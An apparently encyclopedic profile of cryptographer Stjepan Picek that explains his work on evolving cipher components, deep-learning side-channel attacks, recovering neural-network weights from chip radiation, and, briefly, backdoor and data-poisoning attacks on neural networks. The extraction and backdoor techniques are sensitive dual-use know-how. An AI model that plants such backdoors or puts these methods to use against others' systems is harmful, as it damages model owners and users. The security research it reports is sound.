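# Stjepan Picek: from evolutionary cryptography to hardware and machine-learning security

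## Education, university posts and collaborators

Stjepan Picek is a Croatian computer scientist who works on cryptography, hardware security and the security of artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor in the Digital Security group at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. He also has posts at the University of Bergen in Norway and at the University of Zagreb's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing (FER in Croatian). In many of his papers, he and his co-authors use AI methods to design parts of ciphers or break the devices that run them. In many others, they attack neural networks or look for ways to defend them.

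### Four basic ideas

A cipher consists of one procedure that makes a message unreadable and another that restores it for anyone who has the right key. Picek and Jakobovic (2020), in *Evolutionary computation and machine learning in cryptology*, explain this with the field's standard characters, Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice encrypts a message P and sends the result over a channel. Bob decrypts it and recovers P, so D(E(P)) = P for every possible message. Eve reads everything on the channel and must not be able to work out P. Cryptographers assume that Eve knows both procedures and lacks only the key, which they call Kerckhoffs's principle.

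Eve can also attack the physical chip that runs the cipher. The chip's power use, electromagnetic radiation and timing can all vary slightly with the data it processes. Side-channel analysis uses these variations to recover secrets. Typically, an attacker records a device as it encrypts many messages, guesses a small piece of the key, works out what the device would have computed if the guess were right, and checks whether the recordings fit. The attacker then moves on to the next piece. This can reveal the key even if the cipher is mathematically flawless. Picek and Jakobovic class this as an implementation attack, along with fault injection, in which the attacker pushes a device outside its normal operating range.

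An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled loosely on natural selection. It starts with a batch of candidate solutions, often random, and scores each one. It keeps the better ones, alters or combines them to make new candidates, and repeats. The user mainly has to supply a way to represent candidates and a way to score them, so the method is easy to apply to different problems, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

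A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. To train a network, a developer usually gives it examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to those answers. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. The finished network's rules are stored in its weights rather than written by hand, which makes the weights valuable to a thief and hard to inspect.

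### Why a cryptographer works on AI

Hardware security and machine-learning security are connected partly because neural networks also run on chips. In the 2019 paper *CSI NN*, Picek and three colleagues worked out the design of neural networks from the electromagnetic radiation given off by the devices running them.

The other part is a way of thinking about failure. In *Sigurnost strojnog učenja* ("Machine learning security"), a survey he wrote alone in Croatian, Picek (2025) distinguishes models that fail because of poor data or testing from models that fail because someone attacked them. Analysing an attack requires describing the attacker's knowledge, abilities and aims, as cryptographers have long done for ciphers. Picek also warns, in a point very close to Kerckhoffs's principle, that keeping a model's architecture secret is not enough to protect it, since an attack built on one model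 often works on another.

The survey separates "security of AI", which protects models, data and applications, from "AI for security", which uses AI for defensive tasks such as spotting anomalies or analysing malicious code. Picek's career covers both, although his side-channel work fits the second label only loosely because it uses AI for attacks. Such work is usually justified as a way to test products. According to FER (2026), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security cited 19 of his papers in 2024 in its guidelines on machine learning in implementation attacks. More recently he has also worked outside cryptography, co-writing a 2025 report on whether AI chips could help verify how developers build AI.

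### The doctorate and the posts that followed

Picek earned a joint doctorate from Radboud and FER in 2015. He defended his thesis, *Applications of Evolutionary Computation to Cryptology*, at FER on 6 July. In the 225-page thesis, he argues that evolutionary algorithms should be among the methods used for certain hard problems in cryptology.

Picek and Domagoj Jakobović call the degree a "double doctorate", which normally means that each university confers its own degree for the same thesis. A joint doctorate, strictly speaking, leads to a single shared diploma. They name three supervisors: Lejla Batina and Elena Marchiori at Radboud, and Jakobović at FER. The computer scientist William Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, lists Professor B.P.F. Jacobs and Batina for Radboud and leaves out Marchiori. The two accounts are probably compatible, because Dutch universities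 at the time required a full professor as formal supervisor, and Jacobs may have filled that role while others did more of the day-to-day work. The Croatian thesis record also names Jakobović as mentor.

After his doctorate, Picek went to KU Leuven in Belgium as a postdoctoral researcher and then to CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. TU Delft's *Dr. S. Picek* lists the posts in that order but gives no dates. In 2017 he published a paper with Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly, both of MIT, on using genetic programming to detect low-volume denial-of-service attacks, which suggests that he was at MIT around that year. He has also worked for several years in industry and government.

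By 2020 Picek was an assistant professor in the Cyber Security group at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). He still held that post in 2021, according to *Dr. Stjepan Picek*, ICHSA's speaker biography for his talk on open problems in deep-learning side-channel analysis. He seems to have moved to Radboud as an associate professor between then and 2023. Engineering Power, the bulletin of the Croatian Academy of Engineering, lists him as an associate professor among the winners of the academy's prizes for 2022. He received his prize in 2023.

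### Current posts

Radboud University's English staff page, *Dr S. Picek (Stjepan)*, listed him in April 2026 as an associate professor working Monday to Friday. The Dutch version, *dr. S. Picek (Stjepan)*, gave the same rank, *universitair hoofddocent*, in May. He is also an adjunct professor, normally a part-time title, at the University of Bergen, whose *Stjepan Picek* page gives his Nijmegen address for visitors.

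Picek's staff page at FER in Zagreb lists him as a lecturer on two courses, Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning 1, and as lecturer in charge of a doctoral course, Computer System Security. The page doesn't give his rank, a description of the post or a starting date.

FER's news items are more informative. In September 2025, FER listed "Professor Stjepan Picek" among seven of its scientists on Stanford University's list of the most-cited 2 percent of researchers (FER, 2025). The same article gives a colleague the lower title of associate professor, so the choice of word looks deliberate. In April 2026, the faculty included him among "our professors". In the survey on machine-learning security, which he was still working on in March 2026, Picek listed FER first among his affiliations, ahead of Radboud and Bergen.

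This evidence suggests that Picek's full professorship at FER in Zagreb had begun by September 2025. As of late 2026, he is best described as associate professor at Radboud, adjunct professor at Bergen and professor at FER, though it is unclear whether the FER post is full time or how it fits with a five-day week in Nijmegen.

### Main collaborators

Picek rarely publishes alone. A handful of co-authors appear year after year in *Stjepan Picek*, his entry in the computer-science publication database dblp, and they can be grouped fairly well by subject.

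Jakobović, a professor at FER, works with Picek on evolutionary computation. He received his doctorate from Zagreb in 2005 for a thesis on using genetic programming to generate scheduling rules. He and Picek have spent more than a decade evolving two kinds of cipher component: Boolean functions, which turn a fixed number of input bits into one output bit, and S-boxes, which are tables that swap short strings of bits for others. In 2024, they and two colleagues published ECF, a C++ software framework for running evolutionary algorithms. CroRIS, the Croatian research database, lists both men as mentors of Karlo Knežević's doctoral thesis on machine learning and evolutionary computation in symmetric-key cryptography, in which sender and receiver share one key.

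Luca Mariot works with them on the same problems, often using cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. The mathematician Claude Carlet has been a frequent co-author on Boolean functions since at least 2016. A paper by Carlet, Marko Đurasević, Jakobović, Picek and Mariot on functions with an odd number of inputs won the best-paper prize at the EuroGP conference in 2025, according to Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Stjepan Picek*.

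Batina, at Radboud, supervised Picek's doctorate. Their later joint work, which includes a 2023 survey of deep learning in side-channel analysis, is mostly about physical attacks on cryptographic devices. In 2024 they also wrote a short article for a more general readership, "Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence: A Perfect Couple?"

Shivam Bhasin, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, works with Picek on side-channel research. Several of their joint papers address practical obstacles, such as training data in which some classes are far rarer than others, or the difficulty of making an attack developed on one copy of a device work on another. Bhasin and Batina both co-wrote *CSI NN*, the paper on recovering a neural network's design from electromagnetic radiation. Bhasin, Picek and two others edited the proceedings of Indocrypt 2023, a cryptology conference in India.

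Guilherme Perin is probably Picek's closest collaborator on deep learning for side-channel analysis. They share twelve journal and conference papers from 2023 and 2024 alone, nearly all on that subject, and Lichao Wu co-authored eleven of them. Picek's work on attacking AI systems involves some different collaborators, most often Stefanos Koffas, especially on backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears and works normally otherwise. Koffas and Picek have tried these attacks on speaker identification, on audio altered in style and on networks that process graphs.

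### Awards, editorial posts and publication counts

Picek's most recent major honour is Croatia's Annual Science Award for 2024 in technical sciences, which FER announced in April 2026. It was one of 27 state science prizes for that year, according to the Croatian Parliament's *State science prizes for 2024 presented*. The Young Academy of Europe, of which he is a fellow, lists his earlier awards in its profile of him. The Croatian Academy of Engineering gave him its Vera Johanides Award for young scientists in 2018 and its Rikard Podhorsky Award in 2023. In 2023 he also received an engineering award from the Croatian section of the IEEE, the international engineering association, and a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS, a major academic conference on computer security.

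The same profile lists him as an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, *IEEE Transactions on Emerging Topics in Computing*, the *Journal of Cryptographic Engineering* and the *International Journal of Information Security*. He belongs to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, and was a general co-chair of Eurocrypt 2020, a leading cryptography conference.

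Counts of his publications vary by date and by what they include. His 2021 ICHSA biography credits him with more than 80 refereed papers. His Young Academy of Europe profile, still online in May 2026, gives more than 180 papers and more than 50 invited talks, but its latest datable item is from 2023, so the paper count may well be a few years old. By early 2025, dblp had numbered 54 journal articles and 159 conference papers (including posters and short papers). FER reports 5,691 Google Scholar citations, 1,406 of them from 2024.

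FER counts 39 papers for 2024 alone. His group that year had 16 doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, and six of his students had completed doctorates by then, three of them in 2024. Output on that scale is group work, and the publication lists seldom show who had which idea or ran which experiment, so credit for a finding belongs to all the coauthors. The Croatian survey is a much better guide to Picek's own opinions, since he is its only author.

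## Evolutionary search and deep learning as tools for cryptography

In his thesis, Picek argues that evolutionary computation is a "viable choice" in cryptology, mainly because it is so general. Genetic algorithms, he writes, are "not only genetic, but also generic". The same search routine can look for a cipher component or for a voltage glitch that disrupts a smart card, provided there is a way to score each answer. For some problems, however, specialised methods give better answers at the sizes real ciphers need.

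### How the search works

A Boolean function with n inputs has 2^n input patterns, so a list of 2^n output bits describes it completely. This list, called the truth table, is the simplest way to encode a candidate. Genetic programming instead stores a formula as a tree of operations such as AND, XOR and NOT, and computes the truth table from it. For an S-box, the natural encoding is a shuffled list of the numbers from 0 to 2^n − 1, as in *On the Evolution of Boomerang Uniformity in Cryptographic S-boxes* (2022). Swapping two entries changes the S-box but keeps it one-to-one, meaning that each output comes from exactly one input.

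In 2016, Picek, Carlet and colleagues used a typical evolutionary loop in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Boolean Functions in Diverse Domains of Cryptography*. The program picks three candidates at random and replaces the worst with a child of the other two, sometimes mutating the child first. The team allowed a million evaluations per run and repeated each experiment 30 times.

The score usually depends on nonlinearity. Cryptographers want a function that no simple XOR of its inputs imitates well, because an attacker could replace the function with the imitation and solve much easier equations. The definition is

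nonlinearity = 2^(n−1) − ½ × (largest absolute Walsh value).

A Walsh value measures how closely the candidate matches a linear function (an XOR of some of the inputs). It is the number of inputs on which their outputs agree minus the number on which they disagree. A large positive value means the linear function is a good approximation of the candidate, and a large negative value means its complement is. Since the agreements and disagreements add up to 2^n, the formula gives the number of inputs on which the candidate differs from its best approximation.

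A small example with three input bits starts from f = x3. This function agrees with the linear function x3 on all eight inputs, so its largest Walsh value is 8 and its nonlinearity is 4 − 4 = 0, the lowest possible. One mutation swaps the two outputs where x1 = x2 = 1, so 110 now gives 1 instead of 0, and 111 gives 0 instead of 1. The new function, x1x2 XOR x3, is still balanced, with four zeros and four ones, but it agrees with x3 on only six inputs and disagrees on two. No other linear function does better, so the largest absolute Walsh value is 4 and the nonlinearity is 4 − 2 = 2, the highest possible for three input bits.

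Larger functions are much harder to improve because many Walsh values can tie for the maximum, and the nonlinearity doesn't increase until all of them have fallen. In *A Systematic Study on the Design of Odd-Sized Highly Nonlinear Boolean Functions*, Carlet, Đurasevic and colleagues (2025) add to the score a fraction that grows as fewer values tie, so that partial progress also raises the score.

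### Boolean functions: close to the bounds, behind the specialists

In the 2016 experiments, genetic programming found balanced functions with nonlinearity 8,064 for 14 inputs and 32,512 for 16. Both are within 1 percent of the upper bounds, 8,128 and 32,640, which no balanced function can reach. These results are less impressive than they look because a random 16-input function already has nonlinearity of around 32,165, by an estimate that Picek and colleagues cite. For 16 inputs, genetic programming closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between that estimate and the upper bound.

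The functions did much worse on algebraic immunity, which measures resistance to attacks that rewrite a cipher as low-degree equations. The best evolved functions reached 3 or 4 out of a possible 7 or 8. The team left this property out of the score because it takes too long to compute. A related measure, fast algebraic immunity, took more than five minutes to compute for one 14-input function, so a million evaluations would take over nine years. The team writes that a function weak against any one known attack has no practical interest. By that standard, the functions they list as their best aren't ready for use in a stream cipher.

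The 2025 study by Carlet and colleagues is a cleaner test because it scores nonlinearity alone. They tried nine combinations of encoding and algorithm on functions with 7, 9, 11 and 13 inputs. Genetic programming did best overall, reaching nonlinearities of 56, 240, 992 and 4,032. The best-known values are 56, 242, 996 and 4,040, so it matched the record only for 7 inputs. Its results for the other three sizes were exactly the values that functions of degree two, among the simplest nonlinear ones, can reach.

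For nine inputs, they then restricted the search to functions whose output stays the same when the inputs rotate, which cuts the number of candidates from 2^512 to 2^60. They also added a local search that tries small random changes to good candidates. A genetic algorithm then found a function with nonlinearity 241. As far as they know, no evolutionary algorithm had reached that value before. Selçuk Kavut and colleagues had published functions with the same nonlinearity in 2007, using a custom search. That search found five such functions among 200 million candidates, while the evolutionary search found one in about 300 million evaluations. Later work reached 242. Langdon lists a 2026 journal version of the study.

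Algebraic constructions, in which mathematicians derive good functions from a formula, scale even better. Picek and Jakobovic concede that these constructions work for many sizes, while evolutionary search has difficulty beyond about 16 inputs. They also say that the stream-cipher designs that motivated much of this work are no longer common, and that evolving Boolean functions is now more interesting as a hard optimisation problem than as a source of parts for ciphers.

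Their best reply is that designers often want something the formulas don't provide. Carlet and colleagues call algebraic constructions inflexible because it is hard to make them satisfy several requirements at once. The 2016 paper gives the example of masking, a defence against side-channel attacks. A masked chip XORs its secret data with a random value, the mask, so that someone probing a wire sees only scrambled bits. Handling many masks adds overhead, so engineers want a small set. Suppose the only masks for a byte are 00000000 and 11111111. An attacker who reads one masked bit learns nothing, because both masks are equally likely, but one who reads two can tell whether the original bits were equal. Resisting more probes takes a larger set, and finding the smallest such set amounts to finding a Boolean function with very few ones in its truth table and a property called correlation immunity.

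Standard constructions aren't designed to find the smallest set, and general-purpose solvers fail above ten inputs. Genetic programming found usable sets for 11 to 16 inputs, including one of 256 masks (out of a possible 8,192) that protects 13-bit data against four probes. Several of the sizes found for 11 to 13 inputs were new. Picek and colleagues had to rely on an unproved conjecture to argue that some of them are the smallest possible.

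Evolutionary search can also start from functions built algebraically. *Evolving Constructions for Balanced, Highly Nonlinear Boolean Functions* (2022) reports using genetic programming to raise the nonlinearity of functions from one known construction above the previous best for that construction.

### S-boxes: good up to seven bits

S-boxes are harder. An S-box with eight input and eight output bits (8×8) is one of 2^2048 possible tables, and its nonlinearity is the lowest nonlinearity among the functions made by XORing its output bits. Designers also want low differential uniformity, which is the largest number of inputs for which flipping the same input bits changes the output in the same way, because attackers exploit changes that occur too often.

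Picek, Mariot and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving S-boxes Based on Cellular Automata with Genetic Programming*, made the search space much smaller by evolving one Boolean function and using it for every output bit, rotating the inputs by one place each time. For 8×8 S-boxes this leaves 2^256 candidates. Each table cell below gives nonlinearity (higher is better), then differential uniformity (lower is better).

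| Size | Evolved rule (2017) | Earlier evolutionary work | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 12 / 2 | 10 / 4 | 12 / 2 |
| 6×6 | 24 / 4 | 22 / 6 | 24 / 2 |
| 7×7 | 56 / 2 | 48 / 6 | 56 / 2 |
| 8×8 | 82 / 20 | 104 / 8 | 112 / 4 |

The 2017 paper describes the results as optimal from 4×4 to 7×7, but the 6×6 S-box misses the best differential uniformity, as Picek and Jakobovic acknowledged in 2020. The results from 5×5 to 7×7 are still much better than those of earlier evolutionary work, while the 8×8 result is worse. This size matters because AES, the most widely used block cipher, has an 8×8 S-box with nonlinearity 112, as *Analysis and Comparison of Known and Randomly Generated S-boxes for Block Ciphers* (2025) notes. Picek and Jakobovic wrote that evolution gets near the algebraic results at 8×8 only if the first batch of candidates already contains good S-boxes.

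The other possible reply to the algebraists is that evolutionary search can find S-boxes that need less hardware. In *Design of S-boxes Defined with Cellular Automata Rules*, Picek, Mariot and colleagues (2017) added circuit size to the score and used chip-design software to estimate the hardware requirements of the best S-boxes. They measured area in gate equivalents, where one unit is the area of a simple NAND gate. Their best 5×5 S-box takes 26.67 units, about 10 fewer than the PRIMATEs cipher's S-box, which has the same cryptographic properties. The S-box in Keccak, the basis of the SHA-3 standard, takes only 17, but it is less nonlinear, so the design needs more rounds. At 4×4, an evolved S-box takes 16.67 units, compared with 22.67 for the PRESENT cipher's and 12 for Piccolo's.

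The advantage disappears as S-boxes grow. The team's smallest 7×7 S-box takes 217 units, while they report that the smallest known circuit for the larger AES S-box takes 128. Repeating one rule for every output bit makes the search easy, but the chip needs additional circuitry for every copy.

At 5×5, exhaustive search can find secure tables of this kind without evolution. Mariot, Picek and colleagues (2019), in *Cellular Automata Based S-boxes*, checked all 4,294,967,296 rules and found 2,880 optimal ones. Evolution is still useful for finding a small circuit that computes a chosen table, since many circuits give the same table. It cut one 4×4 formula from 77 elements to 11. For a 7×7 S-box, the best run went from 23 elements to 13, but the average run only got down to 22.19. At 8×8, the search never found a correct formula.

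### Hash functions and software testing

I think the thesis's claim holds up better where there is no existing formula to outperform. Network monitors, for example, use hash functions to turn the data identifying a connection into a short number for quick lookup. These functions have to be fast and spread their outputs well, but they don't have to resist cryptanalysis.

In *Designing Hardware-Friendly Hash Functions for Network Security Using Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), Hassan, Vliegen, Picek and colleagues evolved a hash function for 96-bit inputs. They scored candidates on how unpredictably the output changes when one input bit flips. Compared with 18 other hash functions on reprogrammable chips, theirs was at least 7.3 percent better on speed measures and handled 4.5 times as much data for the chip area it used. These figures come from the team's own entry to a prize competition,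 so they show the design at its best, but others can easily check speed and area.

DARWIN applies evolution to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it misbehave. Patrick Jauernig, Jakobović, Picek and two colleagues presented it at NDSS in 2023. A fuzzer can alter inputs in several ways, such as flipping a bit or deleting a block. DARWIN evolves the probability of using each alteration while the test runs, favouring the mixes that reach new parts of the program's code. On a benchmark of 21 known bugs, it found 15 faster than the other fuzzers tested. In widely used applications, it found 20 bugs, 66 percent more than AFL, the standard fuzzer it builds on, although only one of the 20 was previously unknown.

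DARWIN is probably the paper behind Picek's Distinguished Paper Award from that conference, but this is an inference from the dates.

### Deep learning for profiling attacks

Picek and Jakobovic give two reasons why AI has had more success in attacking ciphers than in building them. Researchers can judge an attack by whether it works, but no score captures everything that makes a cipher secure. It is also rarely worth changing a finished cipher to use a better S-box found later.

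In a profiling attack, the attacker first records the power use of a similar device they control while it encrypts many messages with a known key. Because they know the key and the messages, they can calculate a value the chip handled during each encryption, typically the output of an S-box. They then train a neural network to predict that value from the recording.

They then record the target device, whose key they don't know. For each recording, the network gives a probability for every possible value. The attacker goes through the 256 guesses for one byte of the key, works out which value each guess implies for each message, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to those values:

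score(k) = Σ log p(S(mᵢ XOR k) | recording i).

Here mᵢ is the message byte, S is the S-box and k is the guess. The attacker picks the guess with the highest total. The attack can work even when single predictions are poor, because a slight bias towards the right value adds up over thousands of recordings.

Picek and Jakobovic point out that the template attack, one of the first profiling attacks, is a standard statistical technique called quadratic discriminant analysis. Deep learning has two advantages over the older methods. The attacker doesn't have to pick out the informative moments in a recording by hand, and the networks can break some implementations that have countermeasures. Evolutionary search can help here too. Langdon's bibliography includes a 2023 paper by Karlo Knežević, Picek and others on evolving activation functions, the simple functions inside a network's units, for side-channel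 analysis.

The usual measures of machine-learning success can mislead an attacker. Suppose the attacker predicts only how many ones an 8-bit value contains, because power use often varies with that number. Of the 256 possible values, 70 have exactly four ones, while only one has none and only one has eight. A program that always answers "four" is therefore right 27 percent of the time, more than twice as often as random guessing among the nine possible answers. Its answers reveal nothing about the key, because they don't depend on the recording.

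Picek, Annelie Heuser and three colleagues studied this problem in a 2019 paper on the "curse of class imbalance". They tried several ways of rebalancing the training data. SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare classes by blending real ones, did particularly well, and in some cases it cut the number of recordings needed for the attack more than eightfold. They also compared accuracy with measures of how close an attack is to finding the key, and found accuracy extremely misleading. This casts some doubt on earlier papers that ranked attacks by accuracy.

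A network can memorise quirks of its training recordings that don't recur on the target. In another 2019 paper, Jaehun Kim, Picek and three colleagues added artificial noise to the recordings, which makes memorising harder and pushes the network towards patterns that also appear on the target. Their network then needed only three recordings from the attack phase to break an implementation protected by random delays. This result applies to one public dataset and doesn't count the many recordings used for training.

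### Does the attacker have an identical device?

All of this assumes that the attacker has a suitable device to practise on, and critics can fairly say that attackers rarely own an identical one. Manufacturing makes even two chips of the same model slightly different, and the measuring equipment is never in exactly the same position. Many papers avoid the problem by training and attacking on the same physical device.

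Shivam Bhasin, Picek and four colleagues tested how much this matters in a paper at NDSS in 2020. They used several copies of the same board, with different keys, and found that single-device experiments can easily overstate an attack's efficiency by a factor of ten. So the objection is right about much of the literature. They propose training the network on recordings from more than one device and using a separate one to decide when the network is good enough, so that it is less likely to learn the peculiarities of one chip. In their experiments this improved results more than tenfold and eliminated the loss from changing devices.

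This answers the part of the objection about small differences between copies. It doesn't help an attacker who can't get a copy or can't learn the key on it. An attacker can often buy a copy of a mass-market product, but learning its key is harder because manufacturers don't usually let customers choose or read it. Assuming access to both is much more reasonable for laboratories that certify products, because manufacturers can give them open samples and the laboratories want to know how bad the worst case is.

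Those laboratories also need to know why an attack works, so that designers can fix the leak, but it is hard to see how a neural network gets its results. In a 2025 paper, Sengim Karayalçin, Marina Krček and Picek studied the internals of side-channel networks around the point in training where performance suddenly jumps. They identified the features that had formed there and used them to recover the secret masks meant to protect the device. An evaluator who can do this learns which part of the defence leaked, which is more useful to a designer than a recovered key.

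## Neural networks as targets of attack

The neural networks that break ciphers also run on chips, so people can attack them in much the same way as the ciphers. Producing a network's weights takes data, computing time and expertise, and Picek and his co-authors treat the weights roughly like a cryptographic key, as a secret that an attacker may extract from a device. They also study how an attacker can corrupt the weights during training.

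Batina, Bhasin and colleagues showed in *CSI NN* (2019) that an attacker can reconstruct an entire neural network from the electromagnetic radiation and timing of the chip running it. They worked on microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in wearables and smart-home devices.

### What the attacker has to work with

The typical attacker in *CSI NN* has legally bought a product that contains a neural network and wants to learn the network's design. The manufacturer has blocked the usual ways of reading the program off the chip. The attacker can feed in inputs, see the outputs and record the chip's electromagnetic radiation, but can't see any intermediate results and has no training data. The network has no side-channel protection, and at the time the team knew of no public implementation that did.

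They tested an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, opening the chip packaging to get a cleaner signal. They argue that with better antennas the attack would also work on a sealed chip, but they didn't try it.

### Reading a network from its radiation

These processors do one operation at a time, so a recording shows the network's operations in order. Each neuron appears as a series of multiplications followed by its activation function, and the two look so different that an attacker can count the neurons by eye.

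Timing reveals which activation function the network uses. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds on average, while softmax took 814. Sigmoid and tanh had similar averages, 189 and 185, but tanh's fastest run took 52 microseconds and sigmoid's took 152.

To find a weight, the attacker guesses and checks, as with a cipher key. Suppose the chip multiplies a known input x by a secret weight w. For each candidate weight, the attacker works out the product for every input and counts the ones in its binary form, because this kind of chip radiates more when it handles more ones. The attacker picks the candidate that maximises

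ρ(HW(x·w), t),

where HW is the number of ones, t is the measured signal and ρ is the correlation between them over all the recordings. In one experiment the team considered weights from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.01, which gives about 1,000 candidates, and used 1,000 recordings.

Unlike a cipher key, a recovered weight doesn't have to be exact. One attack returned 0.890625 for a true weight of 0.89, which the team reasonably counted as a success.

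The boundaries between layers are harder to see. For each new neuron, the attacker tests whether it takes the same inputs as the neurons before it or takes their outputs. The correct assumption gives the higher correlation. Once the attacker knows all the weights in a layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer, and repeat the process with the same recordings.

### How close the copies came

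The team tried the full method on three larger networks, all running on the Cortex-M3. The third is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image.

| Network | Task | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 200 neurons | Handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | Side-channel attack on a cipher | 60.9% | 60.87% |
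| Convolutional network | Small colour photographs | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The second network the team was stealing is a kind used in its own field, where security laboratories test products with such networks and keep them secret from competitors.

The average error in the recovered weights is better evidence than similar accuracy that two networks are the same, because networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. For the digits network, this error was about 0.0025, which is very small for weights of this size.

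An attacker who already knows the network can also recover its input from a single measurement, according to an earlier version of the work, *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018). That would be a serious problem for a device that processes medical records.

### How this differs from copying the answers

A thief can also copy a model without physical access to the hardware, by sending it many questions and training a substitute on the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats side-channel theft as a separate class because it relies on physical or software leaks. A substitute trained on answers may behave like the original, but its weights are usually different, and the thief has to choose its architecture. The owner can also limit the number of questions or make the answers less precise. These defenses do little against a thief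 who measures the device directly, which requires having the device but lets them run it as often as they like and recover the original weights.

Cryptographers have also recovered exact weights from a network's outputs alone. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that these attacks need high-precision arithmetic and fairly small or simple networks.

### From microcontrollers to GPUs

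Microcontrollers are easy to attack. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for AI, is harder because it runs hundreds of calculations at once, and each one adds noise to measurements of the others. Batina and several colleagues, not including Picek, have spent years studying how much of the attack in *CSI NN* still works on GPUs.

They started with the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as cameras and drones. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), they read a network's structure from the chip's radiation, but they had slowed the GPU to 76 MHz, about a twelfth of its top speed.

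Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, then extracted weights as well. They report recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network on the Jetson Nano, and 316 from the first layer on the newer Jetson Orin Nano. Recording took ten days on the Nano and one on the Orin Nano, and each weight then took five or six minutes to compute. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one machine over eleven years, although the work is easy to split among many machines. The team says it lacked the resources for a full extraction, but that a rich company or a state would have them. It expects data-centre GPUs to be vulnerable too, at greater expense, because an attacker may need several probes to cover the chip.

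Much of the computation in modern AI happens in Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that specialise in multiplying matrices. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked these on the Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, using inputs chosen to make this easier. They also recorded the signal from an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop GPU, as it ran a small language model, with an antenna 100 cm away on the other side of a sheet of glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted the eighth. After two million recordings, the right value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates in three parts of the model. The signal clearly carries information about the weights, but they say exploiting it isn't yet practical.

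The most serious challenge to the idea that these attacks scale comes from *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, co-written by Batina, Horvath and Yuval Yarom, who all worked on *BarraCUDA*. They and their colleagues simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to get an AES key, but copying a trained network's accuracy took about 5,000 recordings for a network with eight layers and 20,000 for one with eleven. For one with 21 layers, 200,000 weren't enough.

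Qaiss and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is rounding. Between 8 and 16, the numbers that 16-bit arithmetic can represent are about 0.008 apart. If a neuron's running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so an attacker can't use that step to distinguish two weights that give those products. The second is that a network discards information as data passes through it, so the inputs to deeper layers vary less and the attacker has less to compare.

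The attack failed almost immediately when noise was added at the level estimated for the *BarraCUDA* measurements. With over 12 million simulated recordings of a trained network, it got 33.9 percent of the first layer's weights exactly right and 1.74 percent of the second's. *BarraCUDA* had predicted that the number of recordings needed would not grow with depth. It had used random weights, which turn out to be a poor substitute for trained ones.

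Other groups have attacked different hardware. Ashley Kurian, Anuj Dubey, Ferhat Yaman and Aydin Aysu published TPUXtract in 2025, a method for extracting a network's design settings, such as the size and type of its layers, from an AI accelerator. In shared clouds, an attacker may not need a probe. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack in which one customer of a shared GPU works out the layers of another customer's network from delays as the chip switches between tasks. The attack reveals the network's structure but not its weights. *Guess My Weight* (2026) applies a profiling attack to a single 32-bit weight, which is still far from a whole model.

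So *CSI NN* was right that the leak isn't limited to microcontrollers, but its claim that the attack scales linearly with network size looks much too optimistic for deep networks on GPUs. None of these studies recovered a complete trained model from a physical GPU, and the largest language models have around a hundred layers. A better method could change this, since the simulations cover only one family of attacks and don't test integer arithmetic.

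A thief may not need the whole model. Many companies take a public model and adjust a small set of extra weights, so only those weights are secret. Qaiss and colleagues also found that recovering just the early layers greatly reduces the data needed to train a working copy.

### Defences and what they cost

Batina and colleagues suggest three defences, all borrowed from cryptography. A chip can shuffle the order of the multiplications within a layer randomly each time, so that the attacker doesn't know which weight is being used at a given moment. It can mask its data with random values, as described earlier for ciphers. It can also make activation functions take the same time for every input. Shuffling and masking need a good source of random numbers, which takes up chip area and time, and constant-time functions run more slowly. The team warns that the overheads can be huge but doesn't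 measure them.

Horvath and colleagues propose a lower-overhead countermeasure in *BarraCUDA*. A neuron normally starts its running total at zero and adds a constant, the bias, at the end. If it starts with the bias instead, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of candidates from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion for 16-bit numbers. The countermeasure doesn't work for the 8-bit networks they tested, and an attacker who guesses the first pair correctly can continue the attack as before.

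Metal shielding would stop an attacker with an antenna across the room, but not one who can open the device. After *BarraCUDA*, Nvidia advised preventing physical access, which is realistic in a guarded data centre but much less so for a drone. Protection can sometimes be added later, and *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) deals with doing so for Edge TPUs, Google's small AI accelerators.

### Corrupted training

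An attacker who can alter a neural network's training data can plant a backdoor without measuring anything. Gorka Abad, Oguzhan Ersoy, Picek and Aitor Urbieta tested such attacks on spiking neural networks in *Sneaky Spikes* (2023). The neurons in these networks exchange brief pulses, so the networks are well suited to cameras that record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames.

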